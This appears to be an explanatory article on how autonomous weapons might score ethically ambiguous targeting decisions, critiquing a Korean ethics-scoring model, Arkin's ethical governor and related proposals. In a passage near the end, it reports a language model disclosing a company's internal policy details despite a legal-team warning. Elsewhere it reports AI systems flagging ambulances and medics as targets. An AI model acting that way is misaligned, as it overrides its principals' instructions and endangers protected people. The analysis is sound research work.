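# How autonomous weapons could handle ethically ambiguous decisions and unstable ethical judgements

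## What makes a weapon's decision ethically ambiguous or unstable?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. Examples include a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself and a drone that flies into an area and picks out a tank to strike. Some engineers propose giving such weapons a program that scores or checks the ethics of an attack before the weapon fires. The check would add little when the target is an enemy warship alone at sea. It matters in hard cases, where the facts are unclear or principles conflict, and in those cases the score may change sharply because of a detail that nobody would think important.

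### The weapon and the people who use it

The definition comes close to the one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. In the ICRC's account, an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons. It excludes missiles that only lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and software that only recommends targets.

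American policy uses nearly the same definition. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the wording, which expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. One difference is that the governing directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), does not apply to mines.

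People can have three roles in a weapon's attacks. In the first, the weapon finds and tracks possible targets, and an operator must approve each attack. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, and academics speak of a human "in the loop". In the second, the weapon attacks by itself, but a human "on the loop" supervises and can stop it. In the third, a person activates the weapon and has no further part in what it strikes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, compares these vocabularies and warns that people routinely mix them up.

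A weapon's hardware does not by itself determine the operator's role. The American arms maker Anduril markets its Altius drone, which can run a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human back in the loop. Events can also make the operator's role unclear. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a particular formation of enemy tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is hard to say whether the operator or the software chose those targets.

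*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that American policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often say it does. The policy directive requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify a level, and American diplomats have defended this vagueness by arguing that the right level depends on where and how a military uses the weapon.

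### How far weapons in use already choose their targets

Most autonomous weapons in service work within narrow limits. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use them only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with a person watching who can intervene. Offensive autonomous weapons have existed for decades; Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts radar transmitters, dates from around 1990.

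Attack drones that use AI to pick targets are more recent. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that machine vision used at scale in Ukraine has only steered the last stretch of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Software has had a larger role in a few cases. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, around 2024, after software had identified the targets. Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, with no reported deaths so far.

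The best-documented case is a Russian drone strike on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it picked its final target, perhaps a propane tank, by comparing its camera images with containers it had learned to recognise. Their evidence is indirect but fairly strong. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers, had no antennas to receive an operator's signal, and transmitted nothing. However, all the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators had "selected a target category, not a victim", and that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

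Reports conflict on whether the United States has fielded fully autonomous offensive weapons. In July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that it had. In November, an AFP article in Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, said analysts had noted the use of such weapons in American attacks on Iran. AFP also judged that their use is not yet widespread, which fits the rest of the evidence. States were still discussing in November whether to negotiate a treaty on them.

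A product's name on a list of military AI reveals little about who chose the target. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, mark fourteen AI-enabled systems as deployed by 2024, ranging from attack drones to planning software. They also note that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, may switch between human-authorised and machine-executed attacks from one mission to the next.

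### Which legal rules a sensor can settle

The main duties in an attack under international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, are distinction, proportionality and precautions. A force must also follow its own rules of engagement. These requirements differ considerably in how much a machine could measure.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Shape and signature are usually strong evidence that a tank or a military radar qualifies, because such objects are military by nature. They are less helpful for a civilian van that soldiers have requisitioned for a trip to the front, which is a lawful target only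 while they use it that way. The ICRC warns that a weapon looking for soldiers' utility trucks may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

People are even harder to classify. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he wants to sell them for himself, but if he wants to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part. A camera cannot record which motive he has. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France regard it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as an offer to talk. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, a person is presumed to be a civilian where doubt remains, and a similar presumption applies to objects that normally serve civilian purposes.

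Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A program can estimate some of the inputs, such as the blast radius or the number of people inside it, but it can't estimate excessiveness the same way, because lives and military advantage share no unit. The advantage also changes with the wider battle, and states disagree about how much of the battle to count. Several, including the United States and the United Kingdom, judge the advantage of an attack "as a whole". If a drone strikes one radar as part of a concerted assault on an air-defence network, the ICRC accepts that the planner may judge the strike in light of the whole assault, provided the assault is a finite event with defined limits. The same strike, with the same expected deaths, can therefore look excessive by itself but acceptable as part of the assault.

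The duty to take precautions in attack requires a force to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Engineers can measure how quickly a weapon aborts, but whether a precaution was feasible is a judgement about what was practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. According to the ICRC, a technical feature such as automatic deactivation does not satisfy the duty by itself. A force also cannot excuse a missed precaution by saying its weapon was too fast, if a slower weapon would have left time for it.

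Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when and how its members may use force. The American directive requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to follow them alongside the law of war. Commanders write these rules and can choose how measurable to make them. A weapon could follow an order never to fire within 200 metres of a school by using a map and a rangefinder, but an order to fire only on vehicles that show hostile intent still requires a judgement about intent.

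How much of this a machine could take over is disputed, and the ICRC, which campaigns for a treaty, is a party to the dispute. In its paper, the ICRC writes that the definitions behind distinction "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". The word "entirely" leaves room for software to do part of the work, but the ICRC allows no such room in judgements about whether a person is protected. It also holds, though others disagree, that an attack legally begins when a human activates the weapon, so the commander must judge at that moment every strike the weapon might make. If so, an ethics program aboard the weapon could hold back a bad strike, but it could not supply the judgement the commander owed at launch.

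### Three separate difficulties

A decision is ethically ambiguous when the facts, the governing principle, or the priority among principles is unclear. An outcome is unstable when a slight change in the inputs or weights greatly changes the ethical score or choice. These problems often occur together, but they can also occur separately, and solving one may not help with another.

Uncertainty about facts is the most familiar source of ambiguity. Suppose a truck on an empty desert road carries either soldiers or a family. Everyone agrees that a force may attack the soldiers and must not attack the family, so the only uncertainty is about who is in the truck. A weapon that follows the presumption of civilian status holds its fire whether the estimated chance of soldiers is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a realistic cause of this uncertainty, in which a targeting model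 trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Such failures are hard to notice because the models are partly opaque.

Ethical principles can conflict even when all the facts are known. For example, an enemy rocket launcher in a farmyard is about to fire on a village. A strike would stop it but kill four farm workers; without the strike, twelve villagers would die. A planner who counts lives would attack, while one who believes that killing bystanders is worse than failing to save others would refuse. Neither would change their decision if the strike killed five people and saved eleven, so the case is ambiguous but not unstable, and better sensors would not resolve the disagreement.

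It is not always clear which of these problems caused an error. The American company Vals AI found that leading AI systems flagged civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as targets, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). A system that flags an ambulance may have failed to recognise it, which is a mistake of fact, or it may have recognised the ambulance and flagged it anyway, in which case a sharper image would not help.

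A weapon's decision can also be unstable when nobody doubts the facts or disputes the principle. For example, its orders might let it destroy an enemy radar only if no civilian is within 100 metres. If a shepherd standing in plain view 101 metres away takes two steps towards the radar, the decision changes from fire to hold. If he steps back, it changes to fire again. His movements hardly alter the danger he faces, but the decision changes because they take him across the cut-off.

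Some sudden changes in a system's score are correct, however. A soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands passes within seconds from lawful target to protected person, and the ICRC observes that a sensor may register much the same movement when a soldier is about to shoulder a weapon. Because the soldier's legal status changes abruptly, a score that changed gradually would be wrong. A large change in the score is a fault when no morally relevant change in the situation explains it.

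Vals AI gave fourteen systems the same computer-generated image with two descriptions. One presented it as a realistic scene with wounded people and medical personnel, and the other as a picture from a computer game. The description may reasonably affect whether a system agrees to mark targets, but it should not affect which figures the system identifies as medics.

### The convoy case

A drone protecting a convoy films a vehicle approaching beside an inhabited building. The drone's classifier, the program that sorts images into categories, gives a 0.9 probability that the vehicle is military. The number of people in the building is unknown.

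Suppose a drone's classifier gives a vehicle a 0.9 probability of being military. Even if that figure is accurate, about ten in every hundred vehicles with that score are civilian. Its accuracy also depends on where the drone is flying. If the engineers calibrated the classifier on images in which half the vehicles were military, a score of 0.9 amounts to evidence that favours "military" by nine to one. In a district where only one vehicle in ten is military, the odds before considering the score are one to nine. Multiplying the two gives even odds, so the probability that the vehicle is military is 0.5. Knowing for certain that a vehicle is military would still not settle whether the drone may attack it, because the law protects military ambulances.

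A better vehicle classifier would not reduce the uncertainty about how many people in the building would die. Suppose a strike on the vehicle would kill each person inside the building with a probability of 0.2. The expected number of deaths there is zero if the building is empty, one if five people are inside, and six if thirty are.

Even with an exact headcount, protecting the convoy's crew would still conflict with sparing the residents. Setting a threshold also makes the decision sensitive to small changes in the reading. If the drone may fire only at 0.9 or above, a little dust on the lens that lowers the reading from 0.9 to 0.89 is enough to stop it from firing.

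Existing proposals and policies treat such a drone differently. The ICRC would keep autonomous weapons out of places where civilians are present, which would rule out this use. The American directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts some that operators supervise, including those that strike equipment to defend crewed vehicles or vessels against sudden attacks. A supervised convoy drone might qualify, although it is debatable whether a targeted vehicle with people in it counts as equipment.

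Designers have three main remedies. A supplementary algorithm is a second program that checks, vetoes or replaces the first program's judgement in hard cases. Deferral passes the decision to a human operator, and it needs a default action for the weapon to take while it waits for a person or cannot reach one. Adaptive weighting changes the value weights, which set how much each value counts in a combined score, to suit the situation instead of fixing them beforehand.

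## How can a numerical ethics score become unstable?

A proposal from Chung-Ang University in South Korea for an AI fighter pilot combines all three remedies. Honyeon Kim, Chulmin Yun, Jinhuk Jo and Joonki Paik presented it in November 2025 at InCIT, an information technology conference in Thailand, and the South Korean government funded the work. *A Combat Scenario-Based Model for Quantifying Ethical Decision‑Making in Military AI* (2025), the version later published in In Compliance Magazine, gives the AI pilot a formula for scoring the ethics of its decisions. After running the formula on 38 combat scenarios, the researchers concluded that a machine could decide alone where the score held steady, and they called for human intervention where it varied a lot. There are good reasons to doubt that dividing decisions this way is safe.

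### How the formula builds a score

The formula starts with two separate scores, one for national ethics standards and one for the law of armed conflict.

The national score combines lists of principles from the United States, the European Union, South Korea and China. The American principles are responsibility, fairness, traceability, reliability and governability. The South Korean list comes from a defence research institute and includes human dignity and controllability. China has not published ethical principles for military AI, so the researchers assumed that its general 2021 AI norms also apply to defence, and took national security, social stability and centralised control from them. Weighting factors set how much each country's standards count.

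The legal score covers five principles: military necessity, proportionality, distinction, the ban on unnecessary suffering, and honour.

Neither score depends on the state of the battle at this point. The researchers add that through four tactical values, namely how well the pilot understands the surroundings, how urgent the decision is, how likely the aircraft is to survive, and how well the action fits with allied forces. Each value has its own weight, and together they form an adjustment that multiplies both scores. Finally, a weight called delta mixes the adjusted national and legal scores. The simplest formula that fits this description is:

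combined score = tactical adjustment × (delta × national score + (1 − delta) × legal score)

A delta of 0.5 gives national ethics and the law equal weight. The article also calls delta the "national weighting factor", which would be a better name for the weights among countries, so it is not entirely clear what the researchers changed when they varied delta.

One odd design choice is to multiply the legal score by a tactical adjustment. Suppose a planned strike has a legal score of 0.8. If the tactical adjustment is 0.5, the adjusted legal score is 0.40, and if the adjustment rises to 0.6, the score rises to 0.48. The strike is now rated a fifth more lawful, although nothing about the target or the nearby civilians has changed. Urgency does not make it any more lawful to target civilians, though tactical facts do matter to some legal duties, since the time available affects which precautions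 are feasible.

Many of the national principles also describe the machine rather than the attack. Traceability, for example, roughly means that people can reconstruct how a system was built and how it reached its output. An aircraft with excellent records is just as traceable when it bombs a school as when it bombs a barracks. Such a principle can raise every attack's score without helping to distinguish lawful attacks from unlawful ones.

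### What the simulation found

The 38 scenarios range from an emergency request for air support to the recognition of an enemy's surrender gesture. For both the national and the legal score, the researchers generated 100 combinations of parameter values. They also drew 1,000 sets of tactical values from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, of 0.1, and tried seven values of delta. They counted a scenario as unstable if its ethics score had a high standard deviation.

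The researchers then sorted the scenarios into groups, using the average and standard deviation of the score together with similarities in the weights behind it:

- **Stable (6 scenarios).** These include a night infiltration, the response to a chemical or biological weapon, and a decision to shut down an AI weapon. The researchers consider them suitable for autonomous decisions, with the human role "minimized".
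- **Borderline (17 scenarios).** These include a close-range dogfight and a retaliatory strike after an attack on a civilian facility. The judgement depends on which country's standards weigh most, so allies might disagree.
- **Unstable (11 scenarios).** These include a hostage situation, a medical evacuation under fire, and an engagement with drones that the pilot cannot identify. The score reacts strongly to the tactical values, and the researchers want mandatory human intervention.

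The researchers trace the instability to two causes. First, some tactical values have low weights or conflict with each other. In the response to a friendly-fire incident, for instance, different ethical principles emphasize urgency and fit with allied forces, and the program has no clear way to rank them. Second, the priority among legal principles such as distinction and proportionality may be unclear, as when the pilot must decide whether to use an untested AI weapon. The researchers write that such cases need supplementary algorithms, deferral or adaptive weights before any real deployment.

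### Groups that do not match the results

One of the six stable scenarios is S3, a limited airstrike in an area populated by civilians. Under the researchers' rule, a machine could carry it out with minimal human involvement. S22, in which a damaged aircraft must choose its route home, is unstable and therefore requires a human. Almost any lawyer or pilot would assign the human to the airstrike and leave the route to the machine, because the airstrike requires a judgement on proportionality and the route home usually does not.

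The published groups also conflict with results elsewhere in the same article. They contain only 34 of the 38 scenarios and leave out two of the three that the researchers single out as especially unstable on the legal score.

| Scenario | Result reported in the text | Published group |
|---|---|---|
| S11: pre-emptive strike on a command centre | Stable legal score | Unstable |
| S14: emergency supply transport | Stable national score | Borderline |
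| S22: return route after mechanical failure | Stable national score | Unstable |
| S31: escort of civilian aircraft under threat | Very unstable legal score, low national score | Stable |
| S29: response to friendly fire | Very unstable legal score | None |
| S30: simultaneous attack and airspace conflict | Very unstable legal score | None |
| S33: choice of targets in a coalition strike | None | None |
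| S38: recognition of a surrender gesture | Low national score | None |

Some of the mismatches may not be errors, because the text reports results for the national or the legal score separately, while the groups are based on the overall ethical score. The pre-emptive strike could have a stable legal score but a national score that varies enough to make the overall score unstable. Likewise, the supply transport and the route home could have stable national scores but unstable legal ones.

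This explanation works less well for S31. Averaging could hide an unstable legal score behind a steady national one, but the researchers describe the stable group as having a similar structure in both scores. S31 may be in the group because its weights resembled those of the other members. The article gives no standard deviation for any individual scenario and no cut-off between the groups, so readers cannot check this.

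Different scores cannot explain why four scenarios are missing from the table. The omission may be an editing error, but someone using the table to divide work between pilot and machine would find no guidance on surrender, where a mistake means killing a person the law protects.

### What the standard deviation measures

Even a complete and consistent table would work only if the standard deviation were a good sign of ethical difficulty. In a weighted sum, the standard deviation depends on the weights, how much each input varies, and whether the inputs move together. None of these necessarily reflects how hard the decision is.

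*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) illustrates this with a dean who rates lecturers by averaging their scores for publications, teaching and administration, each with a weight of one third. If the variance of the publication scores is seven times that of either of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the final ratings. Putting all the scores on a common scale does not fully solve the problem, because inputs that correlate with the others still contribute more than their stated weights suggest, as *Purely analytic composites* (2026) also points out.

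An ethics score could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its designers give distinction a weight of 0.4 and urgency a weight of 0.1. Over a mission, the distinction reading has a standard deviation of 0.02 because most targets are clearly tanks. Urgency changes by the minute and has a standard deviation of 0.2. Urgency then contributes about six times as much variance to the score as distinction (0.1² × 0.2² against 0.4² × 0.02²), even though the designers gave distinction four times the weight.

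We can check the researchers' explanations with the same arithmetic. If the four tactical values vary independently and each has a weight of 0.25, the standard deviation of the adjustment is 0.05. If one value has a weight of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, the standard deviation rises to about 0.07. So low weights on some values can make the score less stable, but only because they leave a heavy weight on another. Lowering all four weights would make the score more stable.

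Conflict between values makes a score sensitive to its weights, as the researchers say. Suppose urgency has a value of 0.9, which strongly favours a strike, and fit with allied forces has a value of 0.2, which counts against it. If the weight on urgency rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other weight falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the weighted average rises from 0.41 to 0.69. If the two values were 0.9 and 0.8, the same change would raise the average only from 0.83 to 0.87.

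With fixed weights, however, conflict can make a score steadier. If every rise in one value comes with an equal fall in another of the same weight, the total does not change. A serious dilemma can therefore produce a constant score of 0.5. The strike on the rocket launcher in the farmyard is such a dilemma, since people disagree about whether saving villagers justifies killing farm workers. A low standard deviation in its score would not justify leaving the decision to a machine.

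Averaging two quantities that are not perfectly correlated tends to reduce variation. If they vary independently and by the same amount, an equal mix has a standard deviation about 29% lower than either one. This also explains why, in most scenarios, the combined score varied less than the national or the legal score alone, and varied least when delta was close to 0.5. The researchers regard this value as the best balance between national ethics and the law. However, replacing the legal score with random numbers of the same spread would have the same effect, so the result doesn't show how much the law should count.

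How often the decision would change also depends on how close the average score is to the cut-off for firing, which the standard deviation doesn't show. Suppose the cut-off is 0.6 and scores follow a bell curve. A scenario with an average score of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.02 falls below the cut-off about 16% of the time. Another scenario, with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.08, does so about 0.6% of the time, even though its score varies four times as much. The Korean paper sets no cut-off for firing, so its results show how much scores vary but not how often decisions would change.

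### What synthetic inputs can establish

The simulation used synthetic numbers, not data from pilots, aircraft or sensors, but such inputs are still useful for examining a formula. Engineers can use them to find which weight causes most of the variation, compare two formulas under identical conditions, or check whether a tiny change in one input reverses the result. If a score is erratic even with mild synthetic inputs, that is a warning about the formula, so the unstable group deserves attention despite the table's faults.

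A reassuring result is much weaker evidence, because it depends on whether the inputs resemble combat. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 95% of the tactical values fall between 0.3 and 0.7, so extreme conditions are rare. If the values vary independently, a pilot with both poor awareness of the surroundings (below 0.3) and very little time (urgency above 0.7) should appear about once in 1,900 draws. The researchers drew 1,000 sets, so it is more likely than not that they never tested this combination. In real combat, confusion and time pressure often occur together, so a realistic simulation would contain many such cases.

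The researchers also had to describe each scenario with numbers. The bell curve itself does not distinguish a hostage situation from a supply flight, so differences between scenarios must come from the parameters assigned to them. The article does not explain how the researchers chose these parameters or whether pilots or military lawyers helped. An airstrike in a populated area may have come out as stable because of something about such airstrikes, or only because of the parameters chosen for it.

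Establishing whether the scores are right would require comparing them with an independent judgement of what the pilot should have done, for instance through the verdicts of military lawyers or realistic simulation benchmarks. The researchers report no such comparison, and more runs would not replace it. If they combined every parameter set with every tactical sample and every delta, they already calculated 700,000 scores for each scenario, which is enough to give a precise average for the formula.

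### How a score can be stable and wrong

A weighted sum can be stable and still give the wrong answer. In an invented example, a wounded enemy commander is travelling in a marked military ambulance on an empty road. An ethics program scores an attack on the ambulance as a weighted sum of three inputs, each between 0 and 1, and permits any attack that scores above 0.5.

| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution |
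|---|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Safety of bystanders | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Lawful status of the target | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | | **0.63** |

The program permits the attack. If the readings for advantage and bystander safety both drop by 0.1, the total is 0.56 and the program still permits it. If the designers instead raise the weight on lawful status to 0.4 and reduce the other weights in proportion, the total is 0.54 and the decision is the same. The weight on lawful status would have to exceed about 0.44 to prevent the attack. The score would therefore rate well on a stability test, even though the law protects the ambulance and the program has correctly recorded that the target is unlawful.

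The error arises because, in a weighted sum, a high value on one input can make up for a low value on another. The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, a guide to building indices such as country rankings, describes this as a basic property of such scores. It warns that weights are value judgements and that, in a sum, they set how much of one input makes up for a loss in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the inputs instead of adding them, makes it harder to make up for a very low value. In the ambulance case it would give zero. But with a lawful-status reading of 0.2, perhaps because of a blurred image of the red cross, the geometric mean would be 0.57 and the program would again permit the attack. The handbook concludes that neither method is suitable where no gain should make up for a loss.

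The Korean formula allows this kind of exchange at its last step. With a delta of 0.5, and leaving the tactical adjustment aside, a national score of 0.9 and a legal score of 0.3 average 0.6, as do two scores of 0.6. An attack that does badly on the law can therefore get the same score as one that does moderately well on both measures. There is also no neutral way to choose the weights. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) notes that research on decisions with several criteria has usually assumed that a person supplies the weights. Automatic weighting methods also exist.

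Experiments with language models suggest that steady errors are also common in practice. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from financial exams and reports, then repeated the questions with changes such as new wording or reordered answer options. About 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with about 34% of the rest. But because most answers were highly consistent, that group still contained 60% of all the errors. In more than three quarters of these errors, the model gave exactly the same wrong answer every time.

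Requiring more consistency barely helped, because most of these errors were already perfectly or almost perfectly consistent. Asking a second model also helped less than one might hope, because the two models shared consistent errors about three and a half times as often as they would have if their mistakes had been independent. The percentages may well be different for targeting than for financial analysis, but the basic problem does not depend on the subject.

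AI systems in other fields have also given consistent but wrong answers. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models had to pick out genes that met a statistical threshold. They returned nearly identical lists each time, yet some of those lists had no gene in common with the reference analysis. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), AI systems that marked essays gave highly repeatable scores that were wrong in a direction particular to each system. Averaging more scores from such a system reduces random variation but doesn't remove this bias.

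High variation, on the other hand, can be proper, as with the soldier who lays down his rifle, so instability in S38 might be a good sign. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests relevant and irrelevant changes separately. The study gave nine language models three workplace dilemmas. It reworded each one in five ways without changing any moral fact, and separately raised the stakes through five levels. A sound decision-maker should ignore the rewording but may respond to the stakes, as long as its decisions don't swing back and forth as the stakes rise.

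In one dilemma, a support agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial, but in only 2% when it was half the customer's monthly pension. That variation is sensible, but rewording alone also shifted the same model's choices by as much as 99 percentage points at one level of stakes. A standard deviation calculated over all the runs would combine both kinds of variation. The Korean simulation has this problem because it reports a single measure of spread for changes in the tactical situation, which can be morally relevant, and changes in the weights, which are not facts about the situation.

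Claude Sonnet 4.6 also made one mistake consistently. As an agent for a financial company, it disclosed details of the company's data policy in nearly every run. That was defensible when the case was a real dilemma. But the model still disclosed the details in a version where the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer preferred to read the policy online.

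The Korean researchers would apply the three remedies where the score is highly sensitive. The score for attacking the ambulance hardly moves, so the program would not consult a supplementary algorithm, call a human operator or adjust the weights. A supplementary algorithm could stop the attack only if it ran every time and checked the ambulance's protected status directly.

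## Can a second algorithm stop a wrongful attack?

In 2009 Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a program that runs before every attack and checks protected status directly. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that researchers generally consider it the first program to implement ethical reasoning in a machine.

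The governor treats each prohibition as a hard constraint, a rule that no other benefit can outweigh. In the ambulance example, the wounded commander's military value could never justify attacking a vehicle marked with a red cross. But the governor can apply only the rules its designers wrote, and only to the information it receives.

### How the ethical governor works

In one demonstration, a simulated drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The researchers had set the drone's control program to attack every enemy it identified, so the program proposes an attack.

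The governor first turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into simple statements of evidence, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". A target counts as identified only if the certainty of the reading passes a threshold that people set before the mission.

The governor next checks the prohibitions, which the researchers took from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the attack. Here the ban on engaging targets near cultural landmarks applies, because the researchers counted the cemetery as a landmark. The drone resumes its flight, and the governor reports which rule stopped the attack.

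If no prohibition had applied, the governor would have checked for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. It also suppresses any attack that no obligation covers.

Finally, the governor estimates collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and their property. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected harm. It then compares this harm with the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The governor accepts no collateral damage at level 1, up to a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. If the harm is too great, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it suppresses the attack.

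A second demonstration tested this search. The drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

The drone also carried four Hellfire missiles. In the researchers' invented figures, a Hellfire harms civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, so it might have spared the taxi. But each missile had a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. The governor never compared the two weapons, because its search ends at the first weapon with acceptable harm. The search order therefore settles in advance whether a less harmful but less reliable weapon is a feasible precaution, which is a legal judgement.

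Arkin's wider design adds an adaptor that restricts the weapons as simulated guilt rises. It also has a "responsibility advisor" with an override, which an article in Communications of the ACM compares to a big red button.

### What the demonstrations assumed

The demonstrations show that the logic works when the facts are right, but not that a drone could establish those facts. Arkin's team called accurate target identification a major assumption of the research, and Dennis and Fisher point out that the scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. The necessity levels and the table of acceptable harm were hypothetical.

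Translating the law into code also changed it. As written, the landmark rule forbids attacking cultural property, but the coded version forbids attacking any identified target *near* such property. That is stricter, since soldiers do not become immune from attack by standing beside a monument. This error makes the system more restrained, but another could just as easily remove a protection.

The table does not solve proportionality either. If a planner raises a target's necessity rating from 4 to 5, a strike with high collateral damage goes from forbidden to permitted. The governor applies the planner's judgement consistently, but it cannot check whether the 5 was justified.

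### Scoring which of two actions is worse

A list of prohibitions is little help to a commander when every available action violates some principle. Reed, Petty and colleagues designed the relative ethical violation model for such choices (*A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, 2016). The model is meant to advise commanders, not to control a weapon.

The model uses four principles: avoid harming civilians, use force only when necessary, keep the damage proportionate, and do not inflict harm for a lost cause. It gives each action a score:

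violation score = sum over the four principles of (weight × extent of violation)

The action with the lower score is ethically preferable. To find the weights, the researchers wrote six scenarios that each set one principle against another. In one, an army must retake a village. A ground assault would cause about 700 civilian casualties, while an air strike on an evacuated enemy base would cause 5,000 casualties, mostly enemy soldiers, and might escalate the war.

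The researchers surveyed 141 people, of whom 51 had military expertise, 35 had expertise in the humanities or related fields, and 55 had neither. The weights that best matched the experts' answers were 1.00 for avoiding civilian harm, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0.00 for prospect of success. In the village scenario, these weights favour the air strike.

Reed and colleagues report the fit as a statistic that runs from −1 (no matching answers) to 1 (all answers match). Converted into percentages, their results look like this:

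| Who or what answered | Answers matching an expert's |
|---|---|
| Model with the best weights | 47% |
| Military experts | 38% |
| Humanities experts | 37% |
| Non-experts | 37% |
| Random answers | 36% |
| Model that counts only civilian harm | 31% |
| Model with equal weights | 18% |

The experts agreed with each other barely more often than random answers agreed with them. The model's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a model can beat the experts just by finding the most popular answer to each question. If 60% of experts prefer one action and 40% the other, a program that always gives the majority answer matches a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time, but two randomly chosen experts match only 52% of the time. The researchers fitted and scored the model on the same six scenarios, so the 47% may not carry over to new ones.

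The exact weights are less meaningful than their two decimal places suggest. Each action in the survey violated one principle, so if the researchers coded all violations as equally severe, only the order of the weights affected the answers. Weights of 1.00, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.00 would have produced the same six choices. The poor result for equal weights supports this assumption, because two equally severe violations with equal weights would cancel out, and the model would always answer that neither action is preferable.

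An earlier version, the Metric of Evil, weighed consequences instead of principles. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, report that its best fit to the judgements of 35 experts put 90% of the weight on civilian deaths. When Reed and colleagues recalibrated it on the six new scenarios, the weight on civilian casualties fell to 51% and the weight on the destruction of one's own side's utilities rose to about 40%. A shift that large suggests the weights reflect the chosen scenarios as much as any settled military ethics.

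Reed and Jones also acknowledge that ranking two actions cannot show whether either is permissible, since both could be massacres. They propose comparing each action with model cases that experts agree are acceptable or unacceptable. The survey results suggest that such agreement may be hard to find.

### Turning the law into separate tests

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes a program that does check whether an attack is permissible. It starts with a list of options, each combining a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it. It removes options aimed at unlawful targets, predicts the possible results of the rest, and gives each result one value for military advantage and another for civilian well-being. For each option, it multiplies these values by the probabilities of the results and adds them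 up to get the expected advantage and the expected harm.

Each option must then pass five tests:

- Among targets that offer a similar advantage, it must be the one that harms civilians least.
- The expected harm must not be excessive compared with the advantage.
- No other option may have a better ratio of advantage to harm.
- It must achieve the commander's goals.
- It must comply with weapons treaties.

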